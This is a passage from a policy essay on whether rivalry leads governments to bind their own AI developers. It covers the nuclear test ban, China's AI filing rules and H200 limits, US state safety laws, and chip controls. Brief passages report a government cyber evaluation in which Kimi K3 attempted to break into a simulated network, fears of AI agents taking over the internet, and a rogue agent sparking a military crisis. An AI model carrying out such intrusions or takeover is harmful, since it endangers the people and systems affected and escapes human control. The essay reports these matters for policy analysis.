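Each side could check the other from a distance. American aircraft had detected the first Soviet test in 1949 by collecting radioactive dust over the Pacific, and distant instruments can also pick up the flash and pressure waves from an explosion in the atmosphere. Underground tests were harder to identify because a small one can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. To check suspicious tremors, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept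 no more than two or three. The two sides couldn't agree, so they left underground tests out of the treaty, which then needed no inspections.

The treaty therefore did much more for public health than for arms control. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, and weapons designers on both sides kept working. The American military chiefs accepted the treaty on several conditions, including a large programme of underground tests and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere if the Soviet Union broke the agreement.

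The ban is still in force, and none of the three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since, although a party can withdraw on three months' notice. France and China stayed out and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The agreement between the leading rivals was worth keeping even though these smaller nuclear powers didn't join.

### China's filing rules

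Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to complete a security assessment and filing before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, write that a company must file both its algorithm with the central regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and its generative AI service with the provincial regulator. An app that just calls a model already on file only has to register locally.

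The numbers below are cumulative. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), the 2025 figure from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the February 2026 figure from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026). The April figure adds the 72 services listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

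| By the end of | Services on file |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| February 2026 | 796 |
| April 2026 | 868 |

The regulator is not keeping most companies out, though these figures exclude refused and abandoned applications. They also count services, many of them unrelated to frontier AI.

The assessment mostly covers content. Under the authorities' 2024 technical standard, a company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, such as undermining state power, discrimination and breach of privacy. The model also has to refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. The standard directed companies to pay attention to longer-term dangers, including models that copy themselves or help make weapons, but it set no pass mark for these.

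Enforcement follows the same priorities. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly AI newsletter, reports that the first stage of one CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. It also reports that rules on AI services that imitate people came into force in July 2026 and the government was speeding up work on a general AI law.

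A model can pass a test of political content and still be good at breaking into computers. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests that the British and American governments' AI institutes ran on Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models managed six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. China's rules did not keep Moonshot from releasing the model.

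Other Chinese rules could help with safety even though that isn't their main purpose. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* notes that providers of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter text, images or sound, must verify each user's real identity, for example by phone number or identity card. These checks let a company trace misuse and would let it cut off particular groups of users more easily than Anthropic did, but they also make surveillance easier.

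The filing rules probably do little to slow frontier training. They apply when a company offers a service to the public, so a developer can train a model, use it internally and start on the next one while its filing is pending. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing's city government said filings there took two months on average. The city was advertising its services to companies, so the real wait may be longer. Developers also have to screen their training data and prepare for the assessment, which takes staff time but not much compute.

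The Communist Party controlled online speech long before generative AI, and DLA Piper dates China's rules for recommendation algorithms to March 2022, seven months before the first American chip controls. Rivalry with the United States wasn't the reason for the filing rules. They are evidence that a government can bind its own developers during a rivalry, but not that it does so because of the rivalry.

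### Beijing's limits on H200 purchases

China's restrictions on buying Nvidia's H200 have much more to do with rivalry, and they affect training more directly. In January 2026, while Washington was moving to allow sales, iTnews' *China asks tech firms to halt orders for Nvidia's H200 chips* reported that Beijing had asked some companies to suspend their orders. Officials reportedly wanted to prevent a rush to stockpile American chips before deciding on a policy. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* reported that the authorities then summoned technology companies and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary, and told customs officers not to let the chips in. Companies had already ordered more than two million.

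Beijing relaxed this policy slightly in July. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could apply to buy H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, and that the total might be below 200,000. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 H200s, outside mainland China.

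The officials gave no reason in January. One analyst told Asia Financial that Beijing was seeking bigger concessions from Washington on technology controls. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes the policy to concern about depending on American technology. Beijing also wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for running finished models, according to reports CNA cites. These explanations are compatible, and each involves the rivalry. Nobody seems to have suggested that Beijing was worried about what the models might do.

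The policy probably slowed some training, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with roughly the same processing power as the H200, and the stock of H200s in Hong Kong was almost 300 times as large as the number it used. In *Game-changer?*, Feng (2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing had eased the limits in July to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck". Prices also suggest a shortage. CNA's source said a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China by late October, about three times as much as a year earlier, even though Washington had legalised sales in the meantime. Rising demand for AI could explain part of the increase.

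Before November, companies could get round Beijing's limits by renting chips in Southeast Asia. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that many Chinese labs trained their models that way until Washington restricted the rentals too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the American rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of his company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Losing the rentals would have mattered less, though, if Beijing had let in more of the chips Washington had already approved.

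It is too early to tell whether Beijing's policy will last. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips in November, which left Beijing with little to block except the stock in Hong Kong. Chinese analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) expected demand for affordable AI services to speed up the move to Chinese chips, though Tao was writing for state media. If Chinese chips become good enough, companies may no longer need official pressure to buy them.

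### Which conditions held

These rules met the four conditions for a domestic rule to very different degrees.

| Rule | Protected the lead | Matched by the rival | Little delay | Prevented harm at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Yes, by its secrecy rules | No | Yes for weapons, no for private power | To some extent |
| Encryption controls | No | No | No | No |
| Test ban | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
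| China's filing rules | No | No | Yes | Yes, in Beijing's view |
| China's H200 limits | Perhaps in the long run | No | No | No |

The secrecy rules probably delayed the Soviet bomb less than Congress hoped, because Soviet spies had obtained many of the most useful secrets before the act took effect. The "yes" in the table means only that Congress could reasonably expect secrecy to help.

The encryption controls met none of the conditions, which fits their collapse within a decade. They were aimed abroad, so Congress never had to accept them as a domestic rule, and their harm to Americans was a side effect. The controls may well have helped intelligence agencies, as their supporters would argue, but software companies and their customers couldn't see that benefit.

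The test ban met three conditions and was the only rule that a rival matched. It also did the most for safety relative to how much it set the rivals back. Allowing underground tests was essential to this, because it kept the delay small enough for both militaries to accept.

Beijing's H200 limits are the hardest to reconcile with the race argument, because they took compute away from China's own AI developers while those developers were behind. The limits make sense if Beijing is preparing for a long contest, so even a government that cares only about winning can restrict its own developers.

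### How far nuclear weapons and software resemble AI

Training a frontier model resembles making material for a nuclear bomb in that both need scarce equipment that few companies can supply. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that AI's supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each item on the main international list of nuclear exports to control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This concentration helps a government that wants to know who is training large models. Belfield accepts that the comparison would weaken if developers learned to train leading models with much less compute, or across many small sites.

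A finished model is more like encryption software than plutonium. Anyone who has the weights can copy them at almost no cost, and no government can recall every copy once a developer has published them. A rule modelled on the Atomic Energy Act could therefore work quite well before a model's release and badly afterwards.

A limit on AI training is also harder to verify than the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere was. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre, but its buildings and electricity use don't show whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. In this respect, a training limit looks more like a ban on underground tests, which the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on in 1963 because it needed inspections.

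Nationalising all AI chips would also be a far bigger political step than nationalising plutonium was. In 1946 the US government already owned nearly the whole nuclear industry, so few companies had a business to lose. AI developers have investors, hundreds of millions of users and a lot of money to spend on lobbying.

These cases show that rivalry can produce rules aimed at home as well as abroad. The test ban is the clearest example, because two bitter rivals restricted their own weapons programmes and made their populations safer. But none of the cases is a safety rule that a government imposed on private AI developers because of a rivalry. The test ban bound governments rather than private companies, and the H200 limits bound private AI developers for reasons other than safety.

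These cases also can't show how often rivalry leads a government to restrict its own industry, because this section includes only cases in which one did. An estimate would have to include rivalries in which governments imposed no such restrictions. When American chipmakers were losing ground to Japan in the 1980s, for example, Washington negotiated a trade agreement, put tariffs on Japanese goods and subsidised research by American companies, but did not limit what those companies could make.

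## Safety rules for US developers, and what chip controls do for them

By December 2026, three US states had passed safety laws for the companies that train the most capable AI models, but Congress had passed none. At the federal level there were only bills, voluntary reviews of new models and a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main duties | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
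|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (law) | Frontier developers, with most duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (law) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
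| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Large frontier developers | Publish safety information; undergo outside audits | The state attorney general enforces it | Passed in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish risk plans; report incidents; undergo independent review | Up to $1 million a day in an early draft | Sponsors rewriting it |
| Senate draft (bill) | Developers of the most advanced models | Design models to prevent catastrophes | Government could block a release | Not law; no public text in September |
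| Order of 2 June 2026 (executive order) | Federal agencies, and developers that volunteer | Agencies review new models | None for developers | In force |
| White House Accord (promise) | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside evaluator and a board committee | None | Signed on 29 September |

### What the state laws require

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits the risk of a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

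California's SB 53 lets a large developer release a new model even if its tests show that the model gives attackers substantial help in breaking into computer networks. The company has to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases the model, and it may not mislead the public about the danger. If the company's framework commits it to adding safeguards before release, the state's attorney general can seek a fine if it breaks that commitment. The company can lower its standard, though, as long as it publishes the change and explains it.

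A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Developers may worry more about bad publicity, or about a jury learning after an accident that they broke a safety commitment. Still, the law is mild. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, the year before he signed this one.

These state rules bind domestic developers, so they disprove the prediction that only rules aimed abroad become binding, if that prediction covers state governments as well as the federal government. It could still hold for the federal government alone, because state legislators don't conduct foreign policy and so have less reason than federal officials to put rivalry with China first.

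### Federal bills and the dispute over state laws

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set national rules much like those of the states. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that it would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft of the bill included a penalty of $1 million a day. At that rate, a developer that broke the rules for a year could owe $365 million, far more than one fine under SB 53.

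Preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws, has been a major obstacle. The bill as introduced would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office presented this as moving the state standards to the federal level. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would turn the present minimum standards into a maximum. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, criticized the length of the proposed freeze on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

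On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing this with "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also require disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the beginning of December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

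Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, that would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the government could also block the release of some models, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would be much stronger than SB 53, but in September the senators had still not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

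Anthropic has circulated its own draft law. Under it, the government could block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe and a federal judge in Washington agreed. The draft would bar any other official or agency from suspending a model, which would probably prevent another order like the one Anthropic received in June. It would also require testing and independent evaluation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

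The Trump administration has tried to curb state AI laws without a new federal statute. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Two months later the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia plans to reintroduce it.

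Trump can't repeal a state law by executive order, but the threat of losing money or going to court may discourage legislators from passing one. While the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were suing over Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC found that the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

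The White House Accord is less demanding on developers than most of the bills. The companies promised to monitor dangerous capabilities. They also promised to have an internal team and an outside evaluator check their safeguards and report to an independent board committee. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two signatories could therefore test for different dangers, apply different standards, and still both keep their promise.

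### Whether chip controls buy time for caution

Supporters of the chip controls can argue that a longer lead over China gives American developers time to be careful. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three precautions: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He feared that a group of AI agents might take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

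American developers seem to have some time for safety reviews. Epoch AI's average estimate of their lead was seven months, while OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, or about 6% of that. If the chip controls account for even a month or two of the lead, they could provide enough time for several reviews of that length.

But it is hard to find a US developer that has deliberately held back a model for safety because Chinese developers were far enough behind to allow the delay. US developers sometimes held back work in 2026, but mainly in response to accidents or government pressure.

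US officials have mostly treated the country's lead in AI as something to preserve. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. If officials think this way, a longer lead won't necessarily make them more willing to give up some of it for safety rules.

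A national lead also gives a company little protection from its domestic rivals. If OpenAI is seven months ahead of DeepSeek but one month ahead of Anthropic, a two-month delay would leave it ahead of DeepSeek but behind Anthropic. OpenAI might refuse that delay even though the US would still be well ahead of China. Chip controls can't solve this problem, because they don't affect competition between American developers. A law covering all of them could solve it, and so could an agreement to slow down together.

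An agreement between competitors might violate antitrust law, though, and some legislators don't trust the companies to make one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has rejected giving them an antitrust exemption or a role in writing the rules. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his alternative, a bill that would make companies liable for harm caused by AI agents they designed recklessly. Such a law could make developers more careful without requiring them to agree on a pace.

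Supporters can fairly reply that the lead is useful even if nobody has used it yet. If a serious accident persuades Congress to require several months of testing, American developers can accept the delay with less risk of falling behind if their rivals are short of chips. That is a good reason to value a lead, but the controls don't themselves require developers to be cautious, and the lead may be gone before Congress acts.

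### What safety rules could borrow from chip controls

The export controls have given US officials practice in measuring compute and finding out who is using it. Some of that experience could help them enforce safety rules at home, though they would usually need new legal powers.

| Method | Possible domestic use | New authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Decide which developers a safety law covers | An ordinary state or federal law |
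| Customer checks | Find out who is renting enough compute for a large training run | A law requiring cloud companies to report American customers |
| Chip-location verification | Count the advanced chips at each data centre | A law covering chips that stay in the United States |
| Licence requirement | Hold back a dangerous model | A law allowing the government to block domestic releases |

Compute thresholds are the easiest to transfer between export controls and domestic rules, and domestic rules used them first. BIS took the 10^26 threshold for its export control on model weights from President Biden's 2023 order. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Fiefia's bill in Utah also use it.

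The performance and density limits in the chip rules would be much less useful in a safety law, because they identify powerful chips but not what a developer has done with them. A hospital might use a few H100s to analyse scans, while a frontier developer trains a model on 100,000 of the same chip. A safety law needs to distinguish the two, so its criteria have to be based on the training run or the finished model.

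Customer checks are harder to transfer. To comply with the November 2026 rule on remote access, a data centre in Malaysia has to know which customers have Chinese parent companies and how much compute they can use. An American cloud company could use similar records to tell a regulator that a customer had rented enough chips for a very large training run. The regulator could then check whether the customer had published the required safety plan.

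BIS couldn't order such reports under its November rule, which governs exports and transfers abroad. Congress would have to extend the checks to American customers, unless the government went back to the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reporting proposal that BIS abandoned. Even then, the checks would miss companies that train in their own data centres, so they would help most with smaller developers that rent compute and much less with a company like Google.

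US law may soon require the third method, chip-location verification, for exported chips. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

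*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version of the text, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and allows several methods, including inspections and software. One possible method is to send a signal to the chip from a server in a known place and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. A server in Singapore couldn't get a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 17 milliseconds. The test depends on a secret key that identifies the chip, so it fails if someone copies the key onto other hardware.

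A different weakness is that the text provides only for "periodic" inspections, as Rehman, who has no legal training, points out. If inspectors come on the same date every year, a smuggler may be able to bring the missing chips back for the day. Random visits would be much harder to prepare for, and nuclear inspectors already use them.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies, warned that the required mechanisms were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who opposes the bill, includes the warning. Nvidia has since weakened that objection. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require some cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are. This suggests that tracking is at least practical for cooperative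 customers, though it doesn't prove that the system will defeat a determined smuggler.

A domestic regulator could use the same technology to find out who had enough chips to cross a compute threshold. But it wouldn't show what the chips were doing, let alone whether a model trained on them was safe. The Chip Security Act also covers only exported chips, and most frontier training takes place in the United States.

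The most valuable power a safety rule could grant would be the power to stop a dangerous release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use an export order to get Anthropic's models withdrawn, because it had no general power to block a domestic release. The Senate draft would create that power explicitly and let the company challenge the government's decision in court. Export officials could bring some experience to the job, but checking where chips go does little to prepare them to judge what a model can do, so the work would need people who can test AI models.

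### Whether chip controls take the place of domestic rules

A more pessimistic view is that the chip controls make domestic safety rules less likely. Politicians can point to a tough rule on China as proof that they are dealing with the dangers of AI, and legislators who have spent months on chips have less time for anything else. Opponents of safety rules can also cite the rivalry with China that justifies the controls. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, says competition with China is the objection he hears to such rules.

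Congress seems to support this view in December 2026. Besides the Chip Security Act, leaders have agreed to put two other chip bills into the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking tools and, after talks with allies, extend them to foreign toolmakers. The FRONTIER Act has not reached the House floor.

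Support for stricter chip controls grew in both parties, while the FRONTIER Act was stuck in a dispute about state law that had little to do with chips.

Since 2023 the US government has more often tightened or loosened chip controls and domestic AI rules together than traded one for the other. If the controls were a substitute for domestic rules, one would expect it to rely more on domestic rules when it loosened the controls. In October 2023 the Biden administration tightened the chip controls and ordered American developers to report on large training runs. In the first five months of 2025 the Trump administration revoked that order and abandoned the Diffusion Rule. That December it agreed to H200 sales and began its campaign against state AI laws.

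April 2025 doesn't fit the pattern, because the Trump administration restricted the H20 without adding any domestic rule. The cases are also too few to establish much, and most of the changes followed a change of president. The pattern suggests that officials who worry about AI tend to favour both kinds of rule, while those who want fewer limits on the industry tend to oppose both. If so, chip controls aren't keeping domestic rules from passing.

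State safety laws are further evidence against substitution. California, New York and Illinois passed theirs while the chip controls were in force. Trump's opposition may have prevented others, as in Utah, but he was opposing safety rules while letting more chips go to China. His officials could cite the rivalry with China against domestic rules whether the export controls were tight or loose.

### Whether chip controls make limits with China less likely

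Critics also say the controls worsen the US-China rivalry and so make China less willing to accept limits on AI that would bind both countries. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced its rule on remote access, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump had put off tougher limits before his trip to Shenzhen that week, explaining that he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there".

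Controls may also make an agreement harder to verify. The former congressman in Townhall compares them with a 1998 law that restricted American satellite exports and led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. If Chinese developers move to these chips, an American location check won't find their largest data centres. The two governments would then need inspections or a verification system that both trusted.

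The shipment figures don't show how many of those chips Huawei would have sold without the controls. The Chinese government was also discouraging purchases of the H200 that year, so looser controls alone would not have kept Chinese developers using American hardware that the US government could track.

Diplomacy has continued despite the controls. In September Trump and Xi agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to alert each other to serious incidents, and Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

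On 19 November, three days after the remote-access rule, the two leaders met in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect this. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had similarly agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and BIS issued its December 2024 chip controls about two weeks later.

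These agreements are worthwhile, but neither government had to give up much. A country can keep humans in charge of its weapons and still train any model it likes. An incident channel might stop a rogue AI agent from causing a military crisis, but it doesn't limit building such agents. Nothing the two leaders announced would let either country inspect the other's training runs. So the dialogue shows that chip controls don't prevent cooperation that requires few concessions, but not whether they prevent agreements that require larger ones.

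A stronger agreement also faced obstacles besides chips. At Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may not have intended to follow through, given Beijing's past resistance to frameworks that could contain its progress. But Trump would have to change his mind before Washington could find out, and lifting the chip controls wouldn't necessarily persuade him.

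In principle, the controls could help, because the United States could offer China better chips in return for matching safety rules and inspections. Trump has suggested that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once the chips are no longer the most advanced, but he mentioned no safety conditions. A deal on safety would also require Beijing to want the chips enough to accept inspections, which is doubtful given its own limits on the H200.

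Liccardo has proposed a more modest bill that would let American AI labs and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared tests and verification methods. Export law may complicate that work, because an American lab sometimes needs a licence to share controlled technical information with a listed Chinese organisation. The US government could make an exception for safety research without allowing more chips into China. A treaty would need reliable ways to check training runs, and researchers could start developing them before the two governments agree on any limits.

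### What a sceptic of AI governance can infer

Sceptics of AI policy work can point out that the chip controls are poor evidence of progress on domestic safety. Persuading Washington to restrict sales to China is different from persuading it to restrict OpenAI, and four years of success at the former have not produced a federal safety law. Sceptics can also reasonably expect state laws to stay mild for now. California enacted SB 53 after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, and Utah's bill failed even though it would mainly have required plans and reports.

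Governments can bind American developers as well as foreigners, and three states have already done so. The record since 2022 is not a reliable guide to the next Congress, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. In September, 107 House Democrats, including Liccardo, had asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. More than two dozen members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety.

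Trump could still veto a safety bill. If every member voted, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Winning that many votes from Trump's own party would be hard, but Hawley's liability plan suggests that some Republicans would support binding rules of a different kind.

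SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and its passage alone doesn't show that governance works, because a developer could publish a careful safety framework without changing how it builds models. Better evidence would be a company delaying a release or adding a safeguard because the law required it to follow its own framework. If large developers keep publishing frameworks that never affect their decisions, the case for scepticism will be much stronger.
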